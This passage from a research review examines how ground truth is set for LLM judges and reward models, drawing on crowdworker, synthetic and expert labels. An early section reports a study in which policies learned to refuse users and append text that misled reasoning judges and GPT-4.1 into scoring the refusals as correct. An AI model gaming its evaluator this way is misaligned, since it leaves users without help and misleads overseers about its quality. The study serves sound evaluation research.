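Liu and colleagues repeated the 2022 overoptimization experiment with an LLM judge as the gold standard. They chose gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning. The experiment went as follows:

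1. gpt-oss-120b scored answers from a range of models, which gave about 164,000 training examples.
2. The researchers trained smaller judges on these scores, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Non-reasoning judges learned to give a score immediately. Reasoning judges, which went up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and then practised with a reward for coming close to its score.
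3. They trained three policies (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B) against the judges, for up to 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning.
4. gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

Most policies ended up with nearly the maximum score from the judge they trained against. With non-reasoning judges, the gold score rose and then fell, as it had in 2022. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly.

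The researchers read about 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found the same tactic throughout. The policy refused the user's request, giving the user nothing useful, and added text that caused the judge to wrongly treat the refusal as correct. From the numbers alone, reasoning judges had appeared to solve the problem.

The instructions to gpt-oss-120b already included a rule to mark down outputs written to win a high score. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to block this particular tactic, but it still worked.

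It also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a system's answers with those of a reference model. On creative writing, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5 and 92.4% for OpenAI's o3. The other two policies didn't reach that level. A Llama policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the benchmark's harder prompts, again by misleading the judge.

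Before training the policies, the researchers measured how well each small judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 738 examples. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold standard (alpha) | Gold score late in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, non-reasoning | 0.88 | Fell |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with written criteria for each prompt | 0.90 | Fell |
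| 8B, reasoning | 0.89 | Rose |
| 4B, reasoning | 0.86 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning, without the imitation stage | 0.86 | Fell |

Agreement on this fixed test set did not predict what happened in training. The judge with the highest alpha led to a falling gold score, and two judges with an alpha of 0.86 led to opposite results. The test examples came from ordinary models, so they couldn't show how a judge would handle outputs that a policy had optimized against it. The last column doesn't measure usefulness either, since the policies whose gold score rose were the ones that had learned to mislead the judge, which became clear only from reading their outputs.

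In this report's terms, the non-reasoning judges had proxy error, which the gold score could detect. The reasoning judges followed the gold standard closely enough that the policies learned to exploit that standard's source error, which raised the policies' gold scores. This may be partly because a small judge that copies gpt-oss-120b's reasoning probably copies its weaknesses too.

Ordinary checks would not have ruled out gpt-oss-120b as a gold standard. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, it agreed with people on 83% of MT-Bench pairs, got 85% right on JudgeBench and had a position bias of less than 4 points. GPT-4.1 was fooled too, but it is also an OpenAI model, so the study doesn't show whether a judge from another company would have been fooled.

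Human raters would almost certainly have marked these refusals down, so the experiment exaggerates how easily this tactic would succeed under human oversight. Anybody can recognize a refusal, which is also why reading the outputs worked. Reading them would work much less well if the policy had learned to hide a flaw in a long program.

### Synthetic labels with a model keeping score

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, asked whether a fixed budget is better spent on human or synthetic preference data. They estimated that a human-labelled sample costs $1.30. In their synthetic pipeline, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the conversations and answers, then Qwen-3-32B judged each pair 32 times and the majority vote decided. Each synthetic sample cost about $0.01 for general helpfulness and $0.02 for summaries.

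The researchers trained three small models separately on human and synthetic data, first on the preferred answers and then with DPO. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, compared the results with reference answers on 2,048 test prompts. Synthetic data produced most of its gains within the first few hundred dollars of spending. On summaries, human data never caught up. On helpfulness, it became competitive only at $13,000, where it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models.

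Price explains much of this. A hundred dollars buys 76 human samples or nearly 10,000 synthetic ones, and the models unsurprisingly learned little from 76 samples. For two models, the 10,000 human samples bought with the $13,000 led to better results than any amount of synthetic data tested, up to 98,000 samples, even with a language model as the judge. Per label, the human data did well on helpfulness.

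Banerjee and colleagues tested prices from $1.00 to $1.60 per human sample, which may also be too high for simple comparisons. In 2023, Dubois and colleagues paid $3,000 for 10,000 choices between two short answers, or 30 cents each. Even at that price, a few hundred dollars would buy far fewer than 10,000 human samples, so synthetic data would keep its advantage at small budgets.

The win rates are harder to interpret because they only show that gpt-oss-20b prefers answers from models trained on another language model's choices. Those models were never trained against gpt-oss-20b, so they could not have learned to exploit its errors. But if language models share preferences that people don't have, synthetic data has an advantage that would disappear with human graders.

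To check the scorekeeper, two of the researchers each labelled 50 comparisons per task:

| | Helpfulness | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The two researchers with each other | 80% | 60% |
| First researcher with gpt-oss-20b | 72% | 78% |
| Second researcher with gpt-oss-20b | 76% | 66% |
| A second model with gpt-oss-20b | 84% | 66% |

Each human figure is based on 50 comparisons, so it is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way. On summaries, the two researchers agreed with each other less often than either did with the model, so they provide no firm standard for judging it. The main conclusion also depends on whether the model's mistakes favour the synthetic side, which the figures can't show because they pool all comparisons.

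The researchers also followed the same instructions as the judge, so the check tests whether gpt-oss-20b applies those instructions as they would, but not whether ordinary readers would choose the same criteria. This matters most for summaries, where the judge must rule out overlong, repetitive or badly formatted ones before it considers coverage and accuracy. These instructions probably helped the models trained on synthetic data, whose summaries averaged 92 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), compared with 213 for models trained on human data.

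Banerjee and colleagues concede that their models are small, and they leave open whether a more capable generator or judge would change the pattern. They also say that a consistent judge doesn't necessarily reflect human preferences, which is why they ran the check. But they don't list the use of a model for scoring as a limitation.

A direct test would be to have people compare the best model trained on synthetic data with the best one trained on human data. Collecting 300 comparisons would cost about $90 at the rate Dubois and colleagues paid for evaluation, which was $242 for 805. I expect the result for small budgets to hold, but I am much less sure about the result for summaries.

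### Language models that play the user

Multi-turn experiments need a user who both replies to the assistant and judges it. Researchers often prompt a language model to play this user, as in the studies with written profiles described earlier. The simulated user's opinions can then become the ground truth.

Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, prompted a language model to rate 2,000 answers as one of 14 characters, such as a child, a professor or a chief executive, and called the result the "True Preference Score". They then combined the scores of ten LLM judges to predict it, and explained 58% of its variance. The paper describes this as variance in human preferences, and treats the judges that contributed most as evidence of what people value. But no people provided ratings for that score, so the paper's ranking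 of harmlessness among the least important qualities reflects a language model's idea of the 14 characters.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) compared language models prompted to act as users with models trained on real conversations between people and ChatGPT. The prompted models wrote less like people. On a scale where 1 means that the text statistically matches human messages, they scored 0.51 to 0.64, while the trained simulators that also gave ratings scored 0.76 to 0.86. This is fairly solid evidence because the standard is what people actually typed.

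The simulators also rated the assistant after each turn, but the standard for judging these ratings is weaker. The ratings correlated at 0.37 to 0.49 with "ground-truth" ratings that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote after reading the conversations. By Gemini's classification, the person neither praised nor criticized the assistant in 85% of turns, so Gemini had to infer satisfaction from a neutral message. Gemini also classified which of the simulators' replies counted as criticism, and it was itself one of the simulators compared, coming first on both measures. However, Naous and colleagues report that their trained simulators also beat prompted ones of the same size on conversations that real users had rated.

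He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, tested how well language models simulate the judgments of particular people. They collected 4,200 judgments from 32 trained annotators, who could choose either answer or neither. The models then predicted each annotator's choices on new pairs of answers, with or without examples of that person's earlier decisions. Adding examples along with the person's spoken explanations raised accuracy by up to 9.9 percentage points, but records of how the person had clicked through the task often lowered it. The annotators who differed most from the consensus were harder to simulate, and a judge tuned to average opinion already misses their views.

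## Crowdworkers and users

Researchers can ask people which output they prefer instead of simulating their choices. A crowd label records one person's choice, made under particular instructions, for a particular fee and in limited time. Researchers often collect several choices for the same pair of outputs and combine them by majority vote or averaging.

Paid raters apply the researchers' criteria, usually to requests that somebody else wrote. Users vote on answers to their own requests and apply whatever criteria they like. Some projects fall in between, such as Anthropic-HH, the dataset whose labels Yeh and colleagues checked with reward models. Its paid workers chatted with a model about anything they wanted and chose the better of two replies at each turn. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,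 let the workers decide what "helpful" meant and selected them by how well they wrote, not by how well they judged. The researchers told the workers that lying isn't helpful, but the workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work.

Users know better than any contractor what they were asking for, as Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out. But a ChatGPT user who is shown two answers has no reason to choose carefully, and the company can't slip in test questions. Cai and Li suggest taking the two answers from models of different quality and counting how often each user picks the better model's answer. They assume that this happens with probability

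$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is how often careful people pick the better model and $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for coin tossing to 1 for full care. If $\mu$ is 0.7 and a user picks the better model 60% of the time, $\eta$ is 0.5. The company would then drop the labels of inattentive users. In most of their analysis, Cai and Li assume that $\mu$ is known and the same for everybody. If it isn't, a careful user who happens to like the weaker model's style looks careless, and the filter removes a real preference.

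### What agreement rates can show

Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on about 63% of pairs, which Bai and colleagues call poor. The figures in Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, look worse, but their labellers chose the best of four texts instead of two. Chance agreement is then 25%, not 50%. The last column below applies the same correction as Cohen's kappa, assuming that each option is equally popular:

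| Who was compared | Options | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers | 2 | 63% | 0.26 |
| OpenAI authors and freelancers, cheerful story continuations | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| OpenAI authors and freelancers, summaries | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| OpenAI authors with each other | 4 | about 60% | 0.47 |

So 46% agreement on four options is about as good as 63% on two. (The 2019 paper is inconsistent about these numbers. Its appendix gives 38% and 46% as the freelancers' agreement with each other, and puts authors and freelancers at 44% for story continuations and 38% for summaries. In both versions the authors agreed with each other more than with the freelancers.)

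Even after the correction, an agreement rate doesn't reveal why people disagree. A rate of 63% on two options fits all of these situations:

- Researchers and workers each pick the better answer about 75% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated.
- The researchers are always right, and the workers are right 63% of the time.
- The better answer is obvious to everyone on 26% of pairs, and on the rest both sides are guessing.
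- Nobody makes mistakes, but the two groups want different things on 37% of pairs.

More labels would help a great deal in the first case and not at all in the last.

The agreement rate also depends on which pairs people see. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest. As a policy improves and its outputs become more alike, agreement can fall even if the raters are as good as before. The researchers gave their labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the labellers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. At least for summaries, then, trained paid raters can agree with researchers about as often as researchers agree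 with each other.

High agreement is a weaker sign of quality when one of the raters is a model. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a benchmark of whether assistants support people's control over their own decisions, had 468 crowdworkers score 900 answers. OpenAI's o3 model agreed with the average human score at an alpha of 0.58 (1 is perfect agreement), while individual workers agreed with the average of the other workers at only 0.32. The researchers examined some of the conflicts and tended to side with o3. However, part of the gap could arise because one person's scores are noisier than a model's, so a model can be closer to the average than most individuals are without being a better judge than the average.

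### Confident answers and missed errors

Some human mistakes follow the style of the text. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to advice. In some runs a hidden instruction told the model to respond with authority, as if it knew the subject well. In others it told the model to sound cautious and unsure, to use simple words, or to use technical ones. One group of crowdworkers then rated each answer's overall quality, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and how complex the writing was. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error. The results for factual errors, leaving out refusals, were:

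| Style | Answers with a factual error, by crowdworkers | By the researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles in the opposite order to the researchers. In cautious answers, they reported about 57% as many errors as the researchers did, but in assertive ones only 9% as many. The cautious answers were probably more accurate because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

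The researchers checked 300 answers across five styles, so each of their rates comes from about 60 answers and is uncertain by roughly 10 percentage points. Chance could easily explain the difference between 20.3% and 24.6%, but not the one between 2.2% and 24.6%. The researchers also knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased.

Workers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But the job paid 60 pence per pair of answers, and the typical worker earned over £13 an hour. That leaves less than three minutes to check both answers for seven kinds of error, and people with so little time will rely on the answers' tone.

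First impressions also seem to spread from one criterion to another. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer the model had written for a different request. Workers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. When a different group gave one overall quality score, refusals lowered it most and factual errors much less. Looking for errors first made people's overall scores depend more on those errors, so the order of the questions can also change the label.

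Assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68. Some of that may be deserved, since a good answer can be a confident one. A reward model fitted to such scores will still tend to reward confidence. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, was more assertive at a given quality score than the other models they tested. They call this preliminary because the models also differed in other ways. (Whether training actively teaches a model to mislead its raters is a matter for a later section.)

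### Choices with little behind them

The workers in that experiment presumably did want accurate answers and failed to spot the errors. In other cases a rater may not have a preference at all. Ghafouri and colleagues divide responses into four types and propose tests that would tell them apart:

| Type | What is behind the response | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | Nothing; the person answers because somebody asked | Ask the same question again later |
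| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot from whatever stands out | Reword the question without changing its meaning |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion about the task, or an unintended reading of the criterion | Change the order of the options; compare how different groups answer several questions about the same quality |
| Genuine preference | A taste or value the person holds | The answer survives repetition and rewording |

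Repetition won't catch people who read a word such as "helpful" differently from the researchers, because their answers can be perfectly consistent.

Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first test to PRISM, the original ratings that Kirk and colleagues followed up two years later. They found 44 cases in which one person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart out of 100. One participant rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. These proportions don't show that most PRISM ratings are non-attitudes, because they cover only inconsistent ratings and the researchers assigned the types by reading the content.

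The rewording test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version. Across pairs of requests with the same meaning, 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

In small samples of raters like those typical of RLHF, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. According to the paper's summary, filtering also moved mean ratings by over 13 points. But in the detailed results, the 13 points are the difference between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half, with the more consistent half rating requests as more harmful. If the halves supplied equal numbers of ratings, dropping one would move the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

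It isn't clear that the filtered labels are better. A person who rates nearly every request at 95 or above can't be inconsistent by 15 points, so strict raters will look more consistent whether or not they think harder. In that case, researchers who filter the labels would be favoring the strict raters' standard over the lenient raters' and mistaking the result for cleaner data. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward model.

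Inconsistent answers can also be worth learning from. If somebody has the weak preference described earlier, picking A over B in 75% of contexts, the majority of five independent answers would favour A about 90% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues apply this argument only to variation that comes from weighing legitimate considerations differently on different days. It fails when there is no underlying preference to recover, as with the greeting, and when the variation follows something irrelevant, such as the wording. Collecting more labels then produces a random majority in the first case and a precise estimate of the wording's effect in the second.

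In Wu (2026), *Aligning to Illusions*, 50 crowdworkers chose between pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to object in 91% of these 200 cases, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. This doesn't make the original choices meaningless, because the workers had nothing to compare the false statement against, and some of their explanations still fitted the answer they had really chosen. Still, the results suggest that asking raters for reasons is a weak check on whether a label is right.

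Wu also trained reward models on deliberately reversed labels. Reversing a random 10% lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, a drop that few quality checks would detect. Reversing the 30% of pairs that were closest did far more damage than reversing the 30% that were clearest. This is evidence against the idea that mistakes on close calls are mostly harmless. But Wu reversed every label in the closest group, whereas a person who was guessing would get half of them right.

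Tiredness might also make many raters err in the same direction, as discussed earlier. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that the same workers may rotate between ranking answers and screening disturbing content, and could carry the strain from one job to the other. Public datasets rarely record breaks, workload or what a rater saw earlier, so outsiders can't look for the effect. If shared conditions make raters' errors correlate, extra raters also add less information than their number suggests. By a standard formula, $n$ raters whose errors correlate at $\rho$ are worth

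$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 raters are worth about nine.

Ziegler and colleagues at first asked labellers for scores from 1 to 10, but found that the labellers adjusted their scale as the policy's outputs changed. A 7 late in training didn't mean what a 7 had meant at the start, which is one reason to ask for comparisons instead.

### Six votes against four

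Suppose ten people compare answers A and B, and all of them know exactly what they want. Six would gain 1 from getting A instead of B, and four would lose 5. If everyone votes for what suits them, A wins by six to four. The average effect of choosing A is

$$\frac{6 \times 1 + 4 \times (-5)}{10} = -1.4$$

so A is the majority's choice and also the worse answer on average. A reward model fitted to the ten separate votes gives A an advantage of about 0.4, the logarithm of 6/4. If the researchers keep only the majority label, even the information that four people objected is gone.

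The votes fail here because they record which option each person preferred, but not how strongly. Bai and colleagues collected the strength of each preference, but they used it only to discard the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally. Strengths are hard to use because one person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better", and the figure of −1.4 assumes that gains and losses are comparable between people.

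Random errors in people's choices can make the vote reflect how strongly they care. Suppose the ten people choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, with these gains and losses as the reward gaps. The six, who care only a little, pick A 73% of the time, and the four almost never do, so A gets 44% of the votes on average and loses. But if all the stakes were ten times larger, everyone would choose almost without error and A would win again, so these errors don't make the vote a dependable measure of strength.

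*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) addresses this kind of problem as one of hidden context, meaning anything that affects a choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who is choosing. It proposes a reward model that gives each output a spread of possible scores instead of a single number. In the example, A should get a wide spread, with a small benefit for most people and a large loss for some. A developer who wants to avoid serious harm to a minority could then optimize the lower end of the spread. The method still can't recover the strength of a preference if the choices never reflected it, and somebody has to decide how much the minority's loss should count.

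### Noise, values or a different question

Researchers who treat disagreement as noise assume that there is one right label and that people miss it at random, so the remedy is to collect more labels. Some disagreement surely is noise. In the 2020 summarization project, researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other. They probably wouldn't have agreed so often if their values had been far apart, though colleagues may also give way to each other.

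On another view, people disagree because they value different things, and a single label discards that information. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues for keeping each annotator's label. (*Selbstzweck* is German for "end in itself.") It objects, among other things, that with aggregated labels a model gets the same reward for a decisive choice whether people agreed or were split. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 examples of divided preferences from each of two datasets and found disputes about length, formatting, personal taste and when a model should refuse. For instance, raters as a group tend to like long answers, but individuals often disagree about how long is too long.

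Raters may also disagree because they are answering different questions. If one chooses the more useful answer and another the safer one, their disagreement is weak evidence of what either of them values. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when one question covered both qualities. When they judged the qualities separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Corrected for chance, agreement rose from 0.23 to 0.38 for helpfulness and 0.33 for safety. Splitting the question therefore improved agreement considerably, but most of the disagreement remained.

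These causes also combine. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which sorts disagreement by whether it comes from the text, the task or the annotator, notes that ambiguous language can lead people from different groups to read the same text in systematically different ways. An experimenter who sees only the final votes can't tell the causes apart. The safest first step is probably to clarify the question, because extra labels on an unclear question are wasted under all of these views.

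### A benchmark made of votes

Frick and colleagues used crowd choices as the ground truth for judging reward models. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), includes the 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes mentioned earlier and scores a reward model by how often it ranks the voter's preferred answer higher. The votes came from 6,120 people writing in more than 121 languages and comparing answers from 20 models. PPE's other half uses answer keys, which the next section covers.

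They argue that with so many voters, individual slips will average out and no single person's taste can dominate. Unlike in a panel, however, each pair gets only one vote, so a careless vote stays wrong for that pair, and slips average out only across the whole benchmark. Tastes that most visitors share do not average out at all. Random slips lower every reward model's accuracy but leave the ranking roughly intact. This may partly explain why even the best judges they tested matched only about 69% of the votes.

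To check their benchmark, the researchers used nine reward models to label training data and trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set of labels with DPO. They put the resulting systems on Chatbot Arena with a few unmodified models and collected 12,190 new votes. The reward models' accuracy on the earlier votes was the best predictor of which system people would like. For these reward models, scores on an older benchmark correlated negatively with how much people liked the systems trained on their labels.

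That is good evidence that the votes predict later votes, and few benchmarks have been tested against what happens after training. But visitors to the same website supplied both the votes in the benchmark and the later votes used to test it. If they are too easily impressed by confident answers, a reward model with the same bias will do well both times. When Frick and colleagues used scores adjusted for the style of the answers, the benchmark's predictions became slightly worse, while those of the answer-key half did not change. So some of what the votes predict is a liking for style, though apparently not most of it.

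### Raters who ask a language model

Researchers can no longer safely assume that a crowd label comes from a person. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026 for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers that a language model seemed to have written. Among those with more than five years of experience, 60% had. The paper also cites a finding that 34% of participants on the recruitment site Prolific admitted using language models for open-ended questions. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

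All of that concerns written answers, where an odd style can reveal that a worker used a model; a click on "A is better" leaves no such clue. There seems to be no good estimate of how many preference labels come from models. The rate could be lower than for writing, since clicking is less work than pasting two long answers into a chatbot, but workers are presumably more tempted to use one when the answers are long or technical.

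*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical check for labels that crowdworkers copied from a language model. The researcher first has a language model answer the same questions. Suppose it calls 100 comments harmless, but careful people would find 20 of them offensive. Two careful workers will mark many of the same 20 as offensive, so their answers match more often when they label the same comment than when they label different ones. A worker's score is the difference between these two match rates. A worker who copies the model marks all 100 comments as harmless, so the two rates are equal and the score is zero.

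In tests on two sets of subjective labels with simulated cheaters, the check was the most robust of the methods compared. It works best when the researcher happens to query the same model as the cheater, and it isn't reliable against someone who strategically mixes their own judgment with the model's. Because it scores workers by what their answers share with their peers' beyond the model's answers, an honest worker whose opinions are unusual or match the model's could fail.

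Copied labels would be especially harmful when researchers validate LLM judges against people. Suppose a judge agrees with honest raters 65% of the time, and 30% of the "human" labels are copies of that judge's verdicts. The measured agreement would be 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.65, or about 76%, which would overstate the judge's agreement with honest raters by more than 10 points.

### When the crowd sets the standard

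Ziegler and colleagues trained a summarization policy on 60,000 comparisons made by freelancers. The policy learned the freelancers' habits and mostly copied from the source text. Whole sentences from the source made up 71% of the sentences in its summaries of Reddit posts and 98% in its summaries of news articles. The freelancers preferred the policy's summaries to ones written by people in 96% of comparisons for Reddit and 84% for news. They slightly preferred the first three sentences of the source, a baseline that requires no training, to the policy's summaries.

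The instructions told labellers to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Copied sentences are nearly always accurate, and checking for copying is quick. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each type and found 26 and 29 of them accurate, so the labellers had rewarded accuracy, but not good summarizing. The labellers judged the policy far better than human writers, and Ziegler and colleagues describe a mismatch between the quality they wanted and what the labellers evaluated.

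They had also warned that it is "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people who trained it. A scripted teacher or simulated user would probably never have produced this failure, because the shortcut came from real people working quickly. Human labels are therefore better for studying how human error affects training, but they are a poor way to measure that error. Hosking and colleagues had to check the facts themselves to discover that assertive answers contained more mistakes than the crowd reported. Judged by the crowd's labels alone, assertive answers would have ranked as the most accurate of the three styles.

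## Experts, answer keys and automatic tests

Some studies build fact-checking like that of Hosking and colleagues into the ground truth, using subject experts or a standard prepared in advance.

In expert judgment, a qualified person reads each output and can give credit to a good solution that nobody anticipated. An expert-written answer key is fixed before any system answers. Reusing it takes almost no effort, but if its author got a question wrong, correct answers to that question are marked wrong. An automatic test is a program that inspects the output, for example by running code on several inputs. It accepts any solution that passes, and it covers only what its author thought to test.

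Many benchmarks combine these sources of ground truth. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes PhysicianBench, a medical benchmark in which an AI agent works through 100 cases using electronic health records. Programs check what the agent did to the record, and a language model grades its reasoning and notes against a rubric, which is a list of criteria written by experts. The agent gets credit for a case only if it passes every checkpoint.

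### Physicians and professionals as judges

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, relies on 262 physicians. They wrote criteria for a good answer, and 186 of them also judged whether answers met given criteria, so that OpenAI could check its automatic grader. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 judgments in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The judgments cover 29,511 cases, usually with two physicians per case, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

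That agreement is weaker than it sounds, because the physicians marked 77% of criteria as met. Two people who said "met" at random 77% of the time would agree on about 65% of cases. If every case had exactly two physicians, the kappa would be about 0.36, close to the 0.38 for the *Safe RLHF* crowdworkers who judged helpfulness alone. One physician's mark is therefore an unreliable label, though physicians may still be better judges than crowdworkers, since they were probably settling harder questions.

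The automatic grader, GPT-4.1, had a macro F1 score of 0.709 against the physicians. This measure gives equal weight to recognizing met and unmet criteria. A grader that always answered "met" would agree with the physicians 77% of the time but would have a macro F1 of only 0.44. By HealthBench's own count, physicians agreed with each other 55% to 75% of the time, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them at a similar rate. (That range is lower than the 22.5% disagreement rate suggests, presumably because OpenAI counted agreement differently.)

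So the grader is roughly as good as one more physician, but it can still have the usual biases of an LLM judge. A later version, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases from clinicians, each with its own physician-written rubric. According to *InclusionMed*, its scoring corrects for answer length.

Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for the source of the disagreement. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked necessary context or was ambiguously worded, but real medical uncertainty made no difference. Better-written cases would therefore reduce disagreement only slightly, since missing context and vague wording explain only about 3% of its variation.

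*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used tasks set by experts from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers. The experts had 14 years of experience on average and based the tasks on their own work, such as a sales forecast or a slide deck. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours. For the 220 public tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a system's work with a human professional's without being told which was which.

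Each expert comparison took more than an hour, whereas Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers had under three minutes to check two answers. In an hour, an expert can open a spreadsheet and redo the sums. The extra time also raises the cost. OpenAI used median wages to value an expert's first review of a task at $86, nearly 300 times what Dubois and colleagues paid for a crowdworker's choice in 2023. At that rate, nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks would cost about $170,000 per system, though experts presumably work faster when they see a task again.

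Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automatic grader built on GPT-5 agreed with them 66% of the time. A tie counted as half agreement with a win or a loss, so graders choosing at random among win, tie and loss would agree 56% of the time. The experts were therefore only about 15 points above chance, and the automatic grader only about 10. When OpenAI showed GPT-5's losing work to a further set of experts, they preferred GPT-5's version in 23% of their ratings.

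The 66% also excludes 12 tasks that the automatic grader couldn't handle reliably, for instance because it had no internet access. The grader agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's own stronger models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to models' tendency to favour their own outputs. But experts also agreed less with each other about stronger models, because those models' work was harder to tell apart from a professional's. Patwardhan and colleagues recommend using human experts and don't regard the grader as a full substitute.

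Style influences experts' judgments too. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best overall result in 2025, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. It did especially well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. Appearance is part of what makes a slide deck good, but an overall verdict doesn't show whether an expert chose a deck for its accuracy or its appearance.

### Learning from experts who disagree

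A single reward model fitted to everybody's labels assumes that the experts share one view, apart from noise. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, which an earlier section introduced for its simulated experts, drops part of that assumption. Its method learns a trust value $\alpha_k$ for each expert $k$ along with the reward $R$, and predicts the expert's choices by

$$P_k(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\alpha_k\,(R_A - R_B)\right)}$$

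If A's reward is higher by 1, an expert with a trust value of 1 chooses A 73% of the time. An expert with a trust value of 0 is guessing, and one with a trust value of −1 chooses A only 27% of the time. A negative trust value in effect reverses the expert's labels. The method doesn't need two experts to label the same pair.

However, the predictions stay the same if every reward and every trust value changes sign. The labels alone can't show which experts are right and which are consistently wrong, so the method assumes that the reliable experts outnumber the consistently wrong ones. In simulations where this assumption held, the method found the correct sign about 99% of the time. If three of five real experts shared a misconception, the method would tend to learn the misconception and reverse the labels of the two who were right.

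It also still assumes a single correct reward, so a doctor who worries more about side effects than her colleagues would appear unreliable. In the HealthBench data, little of the physicians' disagreement depends on who is marking, so a fixed trust value per person would probably achieve little with them. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points. Having more physicians mark each case would probably help more, since a panel of two that splits has no majority.

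### Answers that experts have settled in advance

GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues released in 2023, uses expert agreement to decide whether a question has an objective answer. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A specialist writes each question, and other specialists in the same field try to answer it and then compare their answer with the author's. These specialists gave the author's answer 65% of the time, or 74% not counting clear mistakes they later recognized. Skilled people from other fields did so 34% of the time with unlimited web access.

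The difference between 65% and 74% matters because it separates two reasons a specialist's answer might not match the key. A specialist who admits a slip after seeing the author's explanation confirms the key, while one who still disagrees casts doubt on it. But agreement can't reveal a mistake that the whole field shares, and it favours questions on which the field already agrees.

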